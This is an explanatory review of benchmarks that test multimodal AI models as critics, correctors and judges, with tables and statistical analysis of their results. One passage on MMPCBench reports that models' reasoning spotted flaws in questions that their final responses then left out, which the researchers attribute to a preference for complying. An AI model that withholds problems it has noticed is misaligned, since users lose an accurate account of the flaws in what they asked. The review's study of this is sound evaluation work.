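A critic with F1 scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 has a VISCore of 0.52, which Wu and colleagues would write as 52. The ordinary average is almost the same, 0.53. The two measures differ more when a critic is strong at one level and weak at another. F1 scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 also average 0.53, but the VISCore is only 0.38. A critic that guesses the right verdicts but can't explain them therefore gets a low score.

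Explanation F1 is step F1 with the added condition that the critic's explanation must be correct, so the gap between the two scores reflects how often the critic caught a faulty step but gave the wrong reason. In the first example, step F1 is 0.5 and explanation F1 is 0.4, so the critic correctly explained about four in five of the faulty steps it caught.

Step scores also cover bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which answer scores miss. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) builds a test from such cases. It takes fairly easy visual questions that several models answer correctly, and pairs a clean chain of reasoning with a flawed one. The flaw may be a misread picture, an invalid inference or a small slip such as a wrong unit, but the final answer stays correct. The judge has to prefer the clean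 chain, and knowing the answer doesn't help.

In Wu and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o had a VISCore of 52.4, and a trained human annotator scored 86.5. The gap exaggerates the human advantage, because the annotator had the answer key and the models did not. Knowing the correct answer makes it almost automatic to judge the final answer and much easier to find a faulty step. The human score is better read as a ceiling, the level of agreement with the labels that a careful person reaches with the key, than as an estimate of how well people would do without it.

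### Three ways critics fail

Wu and colleagues describe three common patterns in the critics' mistakes, one of which is missing errors of visual perception. A step such as "the graph is symmetric around (2, 0)" reads smoothly, and critics often accept it without checking the picture.

Newer models have a related problem with their own reasoning. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, inserted one false sentence about the picture, such as the wrong colour for a wall, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested ten open-weight models on 3,000 questions about natural scenes, charts and mathematics. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly both with no inserted sentence and with a true one, to make sure it could see the relevant detail.

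On natural scenes, the models recovered from the false sentence and answered correctly only 50 percent of the time. With a neutral sentence in the same position, accuracy was 94 percent, so inserting a sentence did little harm by itself. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the picture with a written description, the models recovered 86 percent of the time. They recovered just 47.5 percent of the time on questions that a model had answered with more than 99 percent confidence, so uncertainty about the picture does not explain the failures. The models' attention still fell on the object in question, but their reasoning almost never challenged the false claim.

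The models recovered more often on charts (69 percent) and mathematics (78 percent), probably because a false number often contradicts other numbers on the page, whereas a wrong wall colour is as plausible as the right one. Recovery also varied widely between models. On natural scenes, Gemma-4-26B recovered 84 percent of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL 16 percent.

These figures don't measure how often critics detect errors, because a critic reads someone else's answer and is told to evaluate it. Moving the false sentence into the user's prompt made some models more likely to accept it and others less likely. The experiment does show that a model can perceive a detail correctly and still fail to check a statement against it, so builders should not assume that a model with accurate perception will be a good critic.

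Some critics also rarely call anything incorrect. This lowers their recall of errors, but their accuracy can still look high when most answers are right, as in VISCO. *Let's Think in Two Steps* calls a similar tendency *agreement bias* and points out that training a model on work that such a checker wrongly approved is likely to carry the mistakes into the model. Plausible explanations for wrong answers are a separate problem, but they may make this tendency stronger.

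In the remaining pattern, which also appeared in VISCO's planted-error test, the critic rejects the steps after an error as if the error had spread to them. This lowers precision. If a critic rejected every step in VISCO's wrong answers, 39 percent of the rejected steps would be correct.

The last two patterns are opposite errors, so it is hard to fix both with a simple instruction. Telling a critic to be stricter may help it reject a bad answer, but may also make it reject more good steps. Lyu and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off when they prompted models to check the inserted sentence. The models began to "correct" true sentences. Steering the models' attention towards the image did not work either. Training them on examples of successful recovery helped, and the improvement carried over to a phrasing of the false claim that was not in the training examples.

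### Checking each claim against the picture

Wu and colleagues propose a procedure called *LookBack*, which needs no training. It makes the critic return to the picture for each piece of information in the answer:

1. The critic goes through the reasoning step by step and picks out the individual claims that depend on the picture.
2. It turns each claim into a small question about the picture.
3. It looks at the picture again and answers each question.
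4. It compares its answers with the original claims, then uses the results to judge each step and write the critique.

In VISCO's symmetry example, the critic would ask where the graph's centre of symmetry is. If it read (0, 0) from the picture, it would notice the conflict with the answer's (2, 0). It could accept the previous step, which defines a centre of symmetry, because the check found nothing wrong there.

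LookBack improved critique and correction by up to 13.5 percent, likely because it separates looking at the image from judging the answer. It replaces the broad question of whether an answer is right with several narrow ones that the model is better at answering. The model that misjudged the park-bench answers, for example, replied correctly when asked the question directly.

A critic that misreads the picture once may misread it again, and the procedure will then confirm a false claim or cast doubt on a true one. The procedure also misses steps that are wrong only because of bad arithmetic, since they make no false claim about the picture. It is slower than a plain critique because each answer requires many small questions instead of one request.

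*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) uses three model judges to score each step from 0 to 1 while the reasoning is still being written. One judge checks the step against the picture, another checks its logic, and the third checks whether it stays on the question. A formula then moves each score part of the way towards the others, moving the visual judge's score least. The system accepts a step if the average of the adjusted scores is above 0.6 and their spread is below 0.1.

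The formula matters when the judges disagree. A step scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 has the same average as a step scored 0.7 by all three judges, so a simple average would treat them alike, and an error that only one judge could notice might get through. VERDICT accepts the step with three scores of 0.7 but rejects the other because the logic judge's low score leaves too much spread even after adjustment.

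VERDICT improved models' final answers by up to 5.95 percent across six benchmarks and did not make them worse on any. Better final answers are only indirect evidence of better error detection. Sinha and colleagues also found that the adjusted scores work better for ranking candidate steps than for classifying them as right or wrong. VERDICT is therefore more useful for choosing how a chain of reasoning should continue than for giving the verdicts a detection benchmark requires.

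### Results for newer models

The MM-CRITIC and VISCO results come from old models. MMErroR and MMPCBench cover newer ones, up to early 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what the best critics can do today.

In MMErroR, each chain of reasoning contains one planted error, and the critic has to name its type. Shi and colleagues ran one version in which they told the critic that there was an error, and another in which it could also answer "No Error". The figures are percentages of chains for which the critic named the right type.

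| Critic | Told there is an error | "No Error" allowed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7 | 61.4 | 5.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 64.8 | 54.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3 | 58.5 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.2 | 51.6 | 8.6 |
| Grok-4 | 60.2 | 47.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 59.3 | 50.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 58.2 | 40.0 | 18.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 50.2 | 28.7 | 21.5 |
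| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 43.0 | 36.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.1 | 19.7 | 19.3 |

Human experts named the right error type for 76 to 90 percent of the chains. Shi and colleagues give a random baseline of 23 percent, but knowledge errors make up 44 percent of the set, so a critic that always chose that type would score 44 percent. Three critics score below that in the first version and five in the second.

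The drop between the two versions roughly indicates how prone each critic is to accepting flawed reasoning. Maverick loses more than half of its correct diagnoses when "no error" is an allowed answer, while Gemini 3 Pro loses about 8 percent. But a critic that found fault with every chain would show no drop, and MMErroR can't detect that bias because it contains no correct chains.

The two Qwen3-VL-32B models are the same size, but the "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, scores higher than the "Instruct" version. The difference is 16 points when the prompt states that there is an error, and 14 points when "No Error" is an allowed answer. This suggests that training to reason has a large effect on detection, separate from the effect of size.

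A critic can also know the right answer and still misdiagnose the error. Shi and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the original questions from 200 chains whose errors it had misclassified. It answered 74.5 percent of them correctly, compared with 85.5 percent for 200 chains whose errors it had classified correctly. Solving the problem helps with diagnosis, but most of the failures must have another cause. Some may come from the categories, since a critic can recognize what went wrong and still assign it the wrong type, so the 66.7 percent is not a detection rate.

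MMPCBench tests whether models detect flaws in questions without being told to look for them. Li and colleagues gave 14 models flawed questions and counted a flaw as detected only if the response explicitly stated that something was wrong with the question. Responses that corrected the problem without mentioning it got no credit. Three model judges decided each case by majority vote.

On average, the models pointed out 33.2 percent of the flaws. Qwen3-VL-235B did best, with 60.0 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40.2 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 37.4 percent and GPT-5.2 28.2 percent. The models were best at objecting to questions that nobody could answer, such as those about an unknowable future, and worst at objecting to vague wording. They also had difficulty with flaws visible only in the picture, and did not consistently do better when more of the picture was unreadable.

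A model's family mattered more than its size. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 8 billion parameters, detected 53.3 percent of the flaws, far more than any larger model from another family. In the Gemma-3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 12-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues attribute this to how each family was trained, which seems reasonable, but they did not test it by varying the training.

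Some models with low detection rates were very good at explaining the flaws they did mention. GPT-5.1 pointed out only 31.7 percent of the flaws, but its explanations of those earned an average of 1.79 out of 2, the highest of any model.

Li and colleagues could compare the reasoning with the final response for five of the models. On average, the reasoning identified 47 percent of the flaws, but the responses mentioned only 28 percent. The responses omitted 46 percent of the flaws that the reasoning had identified. The share of flaws identified during reasoning was similar across the five models, from 42 to 51 percent, but the share then omitted from the response varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 omitted 28 percent of the flaws it had identified, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision omitted 68 percent.

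Li and colleagues interpret these omissions as a preference for complying with the request. In some cases, the model's reasoning could also have included a doubt that it later rejected. Either way, a benchmark that scores only the final response will count these flaws as missed. A builder who wants to know why a critic fails should score its reasoning separately wherever it is available.

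## Testing whether a critique leads to a better answer

A critique that correctly identifies an error may still not help anyone fix it. To test this, benchmark builders ask a model for a corrected answer, but they use the word "correction" for three different tasks:

- *Answering again*: the model learns that an earlier answer was poor and writes a new one, without any explanation of what was wrong.
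- *Revising from its own critique*: the model criticises the earlier answer, then writes a new one based on that critique.
- *Revising from someone else's critique*: a person or another model supplies the critique.

A model can do well at answering a question again just by knowing the subject. To revise from its own critique, it also has to judge whether its earlier answer needs changing. When the critique comes from someone else, the model mostly has to understand the feedback and act on it.

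### Answering again in MM-CRITIC

MM-CRITIC's correction test measures how well models redo an answer, not how well they use a critique, because its prompt describes the old answer as inadequate but includes no critique. The models rewrote 280 low- and medium-quality answers. GPT-4.1 scored each new answer from 0 to 10 by comparing it with a correction that GPT-4o had written with access to the correct answer.

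The table compares these marks with the marks that the same models' written critiques earned on the full set of 4,471 answers.

| Model | Correction score | Critique score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.79 | 8.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.04 | 8.10 |
| o4-mini | 6.22 | 7.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.22 | 7.08 |
| GPT-4o | 5.98 | 7.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.49 | 6.91 |
| Pixtral Large | 5.41 | 7.54 |
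| Grok 2 Vision | 5.11 | 7.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.97 | 5.94 |

Every model scores lower on correction than on critique, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that correction is harder. The comparison does not support this, because the two scores come from different sets of answers. The correction set has 35 answers from each task type, while almost half of the full set concerns perception and knowledge. The correction set also leaves out high-quality answers, whose critiques score highest. Critique scores would probably fall too if they were calculated for the same 280 answers.

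A mark of 6 for a critique also doesn't represent the same level of skill as a 6 for an answer. A critique with a small mistake can still be useful and earn a fairly high mark, but a short answer that names the wrong brand has little else to earn marks for.

Another problem with the correction scores is that some of the averages cannot come from 35 whole-number marks. Gemini's mathematics average of 7.852 is consistent with 27 marks but not 35, while o4-mini's 5.171 is consistent with 35. The models were apparently not all scored on the same items, and if the missing items were failed attempts, the averages are too high. All 280 answers respond to closed questions, so a program could have checked the new answers. The share that were right would have been easier to interpret than a grader's mark.

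Zeng and colleagues also report no baseline for how well the models answer the same questions without seeing the old answer, so readers cannot tell whether it helped the model, misled it or made no difference. And because every old answer in the test is flawed, a model that rewrites everything is never penalized for spoiling a good one.

### Correction gain in VISCO

VISCO includes right and wrong answers, so it can measure harm as well as repair. The model receives the old reasoning and answer with a critique of each step and of the final answer, then gives its own final answer. Wu and colleagues calculate two rates:

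- The *positive correction ratio* is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes.
- The *negative correction ratio* is the share of right answers that it spoils.

The *correction gain* is the positive ratio minus the negative ratio. Suppose a model revises 100 wrong answers and 200 right ones. It fixes 40 of the wrong ones and makes 10 of the right ones wrong. The positive ratio is 40/100 = 0.40, the negative ratio is 10/200 = 0.05, and the gain is 0.35. A model that reversed every answer to a set of yes-or-no questions would have a gain of zero, because it would fix every wrong answer and make every right one wrong.

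In the example, a gain of 0.35 raises accuracy by 10 points, not 35, because the number of right answers goes from 200 to 230. If 900 of 1,000 answers had been right initially, the same two ratios would mean 40 repairs and 45 spoiled answers, and accuracy would fall slightly. Anyone deciding whether to use such a model needs both ratios and the share of answers that are right before revision.

The ratios also require answers that are clearly right or wrong. For open-ended text, *CriticGen* (2026) counts revisions as improved, unchanged or degraded. Its own model improved 73 percent of answers and degraded 7 percent, while Mistral-7B improved 57 percent and degraded 27 percent. Reporting only the improvements would hide how often Mistral-7B made answers worse.

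Wu and colleagues measured the gain from critiques written by people and from the revising model's own critiques. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Model | Gain with human critiques | Gain with own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 58.9 | 15.4 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 66.4 | 4.4 |
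| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |

GPT-4o is the only model in the table that wrote any of the answers in VISCO, so the other models were revising answers they had not written, even when they used their "own critiques."

Wu and colleagues conclude that critique was the bottleneck in 2024, which is largely convincing for the strongest models. GPT-4o could correct most wrong answers when a person explained the errors, but its gain was 47 points smaller when it had to find them itself. Qwen2-VL-72B was one of the better open-weight critics, but better critiques alone would not have made it good at revising answers. Even with human critiques, it gained only 31.5 points, compared with 50.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

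The gap between the two columns also overstates the value of good explanations. A human critique in VISCO includes a verdict on the final answer, so a model that follows the critique can leave correct answers unchanged. On a yes-or-no question, the verdict alone reveals the right answer. The explanations still seem to help, since gains were larger when the human critiques included verdicts and explanations for each step. This extra detail did not consistently help when models wrote the critiques.

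Even the gains from models' own critiques may have little to do with critique. Suppose a model solves each question from scratch, without critiquing the old answer. If it correctly answers 50 percent of the questions whose old answers were wrong, but misses 20 percent of those whose old answers were right, its gain is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, about the same as GPT-4o's.

One of VISCO's side experiments suggests something similar happened. Wu and colleagues removed the reasoning from the old responses, leaving only the final answers. GPT-4o's gain fell only from 28.8 to 26.4, and Claude's stayed at 25.6. If these models had mainly been finding and repairing faulty steps, removing the steps should have reduced their gains more.

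The LookBack procedure, which checks each claim against the picture, raised Gemini's gain from 24.9 to 36.4 and GPT-4o's from 28.8 to 34.9. This fits the view that critique was the bottleneck. But LookBack also makes the critic answer the original question, so some of the improvement may come from that second attempt.

### Judging a critique by its effect

Some researchers score a critique by whether it leads to a correct revised answer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *RealCritic*, a text-only benchmark, because a critique can reach the right verdict with poor analysis. They had graduate students in science and engineering review critiques of mathematical solutions that Qwen2.5-72B had written. The verdict was right in 81 percent of the critiques, but almost a third of those had poor analysis. Some missed the real error, and others accepted a correct solution while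 claiming to see a mistake in it.

RealCritic has 2,093 solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, about half of them correct. The critic examines a solution step by step, stops at the first error, and writes a corrected solution in the same response. The benchmark checks only the final answer in the corrected solution. In a separate test, each model revises its own solutions to the same questions. Scores are the percentage of final answers that are correct.

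| Model | Solving directly | Revising its own solution | Revising a supplied solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |

Tang and colleagues compare the last column with 50 percent, the score for leaving every supplied solution unchanged, since half of them are wrong. They find improvements of 5 to 16 points. The first column, which shows accuracy when the models solve the problems directly, is a more demanding baseline. Four of the six models got more answers right by solving the problems directly than by critiquing a supplied solution.

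Five of the six models also made their own solutions worse on average. They typically corrected few mistakes and abandoned more correct answers. The exception is o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, but its improvement may be partly an artefact of a low starting score. It scored only 68 percent when solving school science questions directly, while the other five scored between 87 and 94 percent. A problem unrelated to reasoning, such as the format of its answers, could have lowered that score.

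The main objection to this test is that the result also depends on the reviser. In the brand-logo example, suppose a critic objects only to the space in "Red Bull". A strong reviser could look at the picture again, notice the badge and answer "Ferrari", and the useless critique would get full credit. A weak reviser might fail despite an excellent critique, as Qwen2-VL-72B often did in VISCO. The objection applies especially to RealCritic because the same model writes the critique and the correction.

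Tang and colleagues recognise that a model may solve the problem from scratch as a shortcut, so they prompt it to keep the original steps up to the first error. They also wrote a check that uses another model to find responses in which the model solves the problem before writing its critique. Human reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled responses followed the required format, so they did not make the check mandatory. But the check covers only the written response, so it could miss a model that solves the problem in private reasoning and then writes a critique that leads to its solution.

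A critic can also put the right answer in the critique. Qwen's critique of the Red Bull answer named Ferrari and Italy, so a reviser could copy them without understanding what was wrong. In that case the test measures whether the critic can answer the question, which is useful to know but different from whether it can explain the error.

Several text-only projects use designs that reduce these problems. *EnGRICH* (2026) gives every critic's feedback to the same two models and compares their revised answers with the ones they give directly. However, its procedure also samples several answers and selects among them, which could improve the result even if the critiques were worthless. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tests the critique more directly by removing it and keeping the revision step. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0 percent on 500 mathematics problems when it revised its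 answers with a self-critique, and 55.6 percent when it revised them without one.

*RefineBench* (2025) instead tests the reviser alone. It turns each unmet checklist item into an instruction, such as "The response should accurately…", so the feedback does not depend on how well a critic writes.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* provides a useful control for multimodal critiques. One of its prompts has Gemini 2.5 Pro imagine a video it has not seen and write detailed feedback on the caption. If this blind critique helps a reviser as much as a real one, the reviser is probably responding to the request to try again rather than to the critique's claims about the video.

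Benchmark builders could give the same reviser the same answers under four conditions: no critique, a bare verdict, a blind critique and a full critique. How much more the answers improve with the full critique than with the other three is the best estimate of what its content contributes. This requires more runs, but without them a benchmark may mostly rank critics by how well they or their revisers solve problems.

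The effect of a critique can also be used to train critics. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, trains a separate critic by rewarding feedback according to how much it improves another model's revised answer. Similarly, in the project on video captions, people write each critique specifically to fix the caption. Earlier datasets asked annotators only to criticise, and many of the resulting critiques give no guidance on how to improve the answer.

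### Self-correction in newer multimodal models

In November 2025, RefineBench surveyed related work and found no multi-turn benchmark for vision-language models that explicitly tested self-refinement. Evidence about newer models therefore comes mostly from separate experiments, which give little reason to think the problem has gone away.

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. The model then saw its box drawn on the picture and had two chances to improve it. The first box overlapped the correct one enough to count as right on 79.6 percent of 505 test items, but the final box did so on only 17.0 percent. The instruction probably contributed to this drop, because it told the model to find errors even though most of the first boxes were right.

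Tripathy and Krishnan then trained the model on examples of good corrections, and accuracy appeared to rise by 2.4 points to 82.0 percent. But this figure counts the best of the three boxes for each item, and choosing the best box requires knowing the correct one. A benchmark should instead score the answer a user would receive. With the final box, the better of the two trained versions scored 73.9 percent. With its highest-confidence box, it scored 76.2 percent, still below the 79.4 percent of its first boxes. An earlier version of the paper reported only the best-box figure and concluded that the method worked.

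The trained model sometimes produced a better box but failed to identify it as better. Its confidence in a box correlated only weakly (about 0.22) with how well the box fitted. Even when shown the correct box, the model fixed only 14 to 18 percent of its misses, compared with 11 to 13 percent when shown its own box again. The experiment covers one small model and two rounds of revision, so larger models may do better.

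Models have a similar difficulty when revising their reasoning. *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) inserted subtle factual errors into early steps and found that, when models reflected on their work, they relied mainly on what they had already written rather than the picture. In the experiment with false sentences about a picture, Lyu and colleagues found that adding "Looking at the image" before the false claim made all ten models less likely to recover on natural scenes. Models often introduce their own observations this way, which may make their perceptual mistakes particularly hard for them to correct.

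Training may help a model correct mistakes about what a picture shows. *MIRA* (2026) puts false descriptions of the picture into the model's context during training and encourages the model to correct them as it reasons. The paper cites earlier studies in which about 70 percent of errors in multimodal reasoning began with perception, so a reviser that checks only the logic will miss most of them.

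Another option is to give the reviser new information. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that the strongest multimodal systems increasingly improve their answers with an outside source, such as retrieved documents or an object detector, instead of relying on their own judgment. A correction score obtained with such tools measures the whole system, so it is not comparable with VISCO's scores, where models had only the picture, the old answer and a critique.

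## Testing whether a critic can pick the better of two answers

A comparison test needs no grader, because a program can check the critic's choice between two answers against a label. The usual measure is *preference accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the critic picks the answer labelled better. When the critic has to choose one of the two answers, random guessing scores 50 percent on average. This makes preference accuracy easier to interpret than critique accuracy, whose chance level depends on the mix of labels. Preference accuracy still depends on where the pairs come from, what determines the label, the order of the answers and whether the critic may declare a tie.

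### Forming the pairs

If two different models wrote the answers, a critic may be able to choose by style instead of content. Yasunaga and colleagues avoided this for the knowledge and mathematics questions in Multimodal RewardBench. They drew ten answers to each question from a single model, then paired a right one with a wrong one. They dropped a fifth of the questions because all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong.

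M-JudgeBench, the March 2026 benchmark from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, includes pairs of answers from different models and pairs from the same model. When the answers were short, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct one 87 percent of the time in pairs from different models and 74 percent in pairs from the same model. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 81 to 58 percent. This may be because stronger models are right more often, so a critic can do better by recognising how they write. When the answers were long, the gap was only a few points for both critics.

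### What decides which answer is better

Builders take the label from human preference, from a checkable answer or from quality scores that a model has assigned.

People can compare any kind of answer, but they disagree. Yasunaga and colleagues hired experts at $250 an hour and had three of them judge each pair of long answers. In pilot rounds, annotators flagged details they could not determine from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team then told them to consider only major errors and omissions. Unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 61 to 75 percent.

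A checkable answer gives a more objective label, but the label reflects only the final result, not the reasoning. When the experts read the reasoning behind right answers in the knowledge and mathematics sets, they found flaws in so many that the team removed 40 percent of the pairs. M-JudgeBench forms most of its pairs by final answer alone, so some of its "better" answers probably contain bad reasoning. A critic can also pass such a test by solving the problem itself and picking the answer that matches its own, without evaluating the reasoning in either.

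MM-CRITIC uses quality scores. GPT-4o rated each answer separately, and the answer in the higher quality group counts as better. This takes little work and suits every type of task, but a small gap between two ratings may be noise. The training data for LLaVA-Critic, an open-weight judge model, also includes pairs labelled by a model's ratings. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept only pairs whose average ratings differed by more than 0.6, apart from pairs with identical ratings, which it used as examples of ties. MM-CRITIC sets no such minimum difference and requires only that the two answers fall in different quality groups.

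### Order and ties

Many models favour an answer because of where it appears. Chen and colleagues found that two early open models, LLaVA and CogVLM, consistently preferred one position when comparing answers. When asked to rank several answers, LLaVA repeated the sequence "ABCD" from its prompt in 88 percent of responses.

Suppose a critic can tell which answer is better in 40 percent of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the rest. It will score 100 percent if the better answer always comes first, 40 percent if it always comes second, and about 70 percent if the order is random. Random ordering keeps the bias from raising or lowering the average score, but 30 of those 70 points still come from luck. A benchmark builder can instead show every pair in both orders and give credit only if the critic picks the better answer both times. This critic would then score 40 percent, and one that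 guessed at random each time would score 25 percent.

Yasunaga and colleagues shuffled the answers once, when they built their benchmark. Zeng and colleagues do not mention shuffling or swapping the answers in MM-CRITIC, so readers cannot rule out that the better answer appeared more often in one position.

LLaVA-Critic ranks several answers to the same question by comparing every pair in both orders, which takes 20 comparisons for five answers. In each comparison, the judge scores the second answer relative to the first. An answer's total is the sum of its scores when it comes second, minus the sum of the scores the other answers get when it comes first, so a constant bonus for the second position cancels out.

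MM-CRITIC's prompt requires a choice of A or B, which keeps the scoring simple but doesn't test whether a critic can recognise two equally good answers. When Chen and colleagues allowed ties, GPT-4V matched the human verdict on 64 percent of pairs, compared with 77 percent when ties were left out. Part of that difference is due to chance, because a random choice is right a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. GPT-4V called ties about as often as people did, while Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM nearly always picked a winner. Multimodal RewardBench let annotators call two answers equal but then dropped those pairs, so it doesn't test critics on ties.

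### Preference accuracy in MM-CRITIC

Zeng and colleagues tested nine critics on three groups of pairs:

| Critic | Low and medium (208 pairs) | Medium and high (76 pairs) | Low and high (201 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.860 | 0.716 | 0.939 |
| o4-mini | 0.836 | 0.658 | 0.831 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.854 | 0.658 | 0.821 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.835 | 0.579 | 0.785 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.856 | 0.615 | 0.757 |
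| Pixtral Large | 0.858 | 0.542 | 0.744 |
| GPT-4o | 0.848 | 0.589 | 0.740 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.733 | 0.507 | 0.696 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 0.867 | 0.475 | 0.687 |

Every critic does worst on the medium-high pairs, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the differences in quality there are subtle. That does not explain why eight of the nine critics do worse on low-high pairs than on low-medium pairs, even though the gap in quality is larger in the low-high pairs. The critics may instead have trouble telling which answer is correct. GPT-4o gave its top rating only to correct answers, so a pair with a high-quality answer often contains one correct and one incorrect answer. In a low-medium pair, both answers are probably wrong, and the better one may just be more complete or better written. Testing this explanation would require the number of correct answers in each group, which Zeng and colleagues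 do not report.

The medium-high group is also too small to rank the critics. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *N* pairs is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

Gemini's standard error is √(0.716 × 0.284 / 76), or about 0.052. Its 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.716, from about 0.61 to 0.82. The o4-mini score of 0.658 is well inside that interval, and o4-mini's own interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.76.

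Overlapping intervals are not quite enough to show whether the critics differ in accuracy, because both judged the same pairs and may have made mistakes on the same ones. Comparing them on the pairs where they disagreed is more exact. Gemini's lead of 0.058 amounts to about four pairs. In the case most favourable to Gemini, it was right wherever o4-mini was right, and on four more pairs. If the two critics were equally good, all four disagreements would still favour the same critic one time in eight, which is too often to count as evidence of a difference. If the critics' mistakes were unrelated, a lead of this size would need roughly 500 pairs to pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

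Gemini's score of 0.716 also can't come from all 76 pairs, since 0.716 × 76 is not a whole number, so some of its responses were apparently missing. Only Gemini, o4-mini and Maverick scored clearly above chance on this group.

The low-high group supports a firmer conclusion. Gemini's interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.97 and o4-mini's from 0.78 to 0.88. These don't overlap, so Gemini's lead is real, at least on these labels. Surprisingly, Maverick performs about as well as o4-mini on all three groups, even though it had the lowest critique and correction scores of these nine models. Evidently a model can be good at choosing between answers even when it is poor at explaining or repairing them.

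### Choosing, scoring and ranking

Chen and colleagues compared scoring, choosing and ranking on about 17,000 answers they collected from six multimodal models. The questions came from 14 datasets, including captions, charts and mathematics. The judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, and six of the paper's authors supplied the human judgments.

GPT-4V came closest to the human judgments in all three settings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with human scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. This correlation cannot be compared directly with its 77 percent accuracy on pairs, but Chen and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed with the judgments. These reviewers agreed with 79 percent of GPT-4V's choices between two answers, 70 percent of its scores and 62 percent of its rankings.

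GPT-4V's choices between two answers were also more stable than its scores or rankings. When the researchers repeated each judgment six times, it gave the same result in more than half of the runs for 68 percent of pairs, 61 percent of scores and 42 percent of rankings. Some of the difference arises because a ranking of several answers has many more possible outcomes than a choice between A and B.

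Scores can also do little to show which answer is better. Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM gave most answers a score of about 4. Comparing two answers forces the judge to pick one, which makes comparison a natural choice for ranking models or producing training data. However, picking the better answer does not show whether both are wrong.

### What a total score hides

Newer benchmarks focus on pairs of answers. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) added separate human preferences for each of several criteria. The table gives one strong result for each of the five main benchmarks. Those for VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench come from the M-JudgeBench paper.

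| Benchmark | What decides the label | Strong result | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | Human preference | GPT-4V, 77.3%, ties left out | 50% |
| VL-RewardBench | One overall preference | UnifiedReward-7B with extra training, 81.6% | 50% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Human judgment or a checkable answer | R1-Reward, 80.1%, safety left out | 50% |
| Multi-Crit, open-ended | Human preference on each criterion | o4-mini, 32.8% right on all criteria | About 10% |
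| Multi-Crit, reasoning | Human preference on each criterion | o4-mini, 53.2% right on all criteria | About 10% |
| M-JudgeBench | Mostly a checkable answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 64.8% | 50% |

More recently, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) reported in *FairJudge* that their 8-billion-parameter judge reached 69.5 percent on MLLM-as-a-Judge. They averaged over ten datasets instead of 14, so the figure is not directly comparable with GPT-4V's. The newest general models in all these results date from 2025, and stronger ones released since then would probably do better. A high score also does not necessarily mean that a critic looked carefully at the image, since re-analyses of two of these benchmarks found that judges barely used it.

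Two models can have the same overall score on Multimodal RewardBench and still differ widely by category. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 72.0 percent on its 5,211 pairs. Gemini scored 94.5 percent on social bias, compared with 76.8 for Claude, while Claude scored 65.1 percent on code, compared with 55.5 for Gemini.

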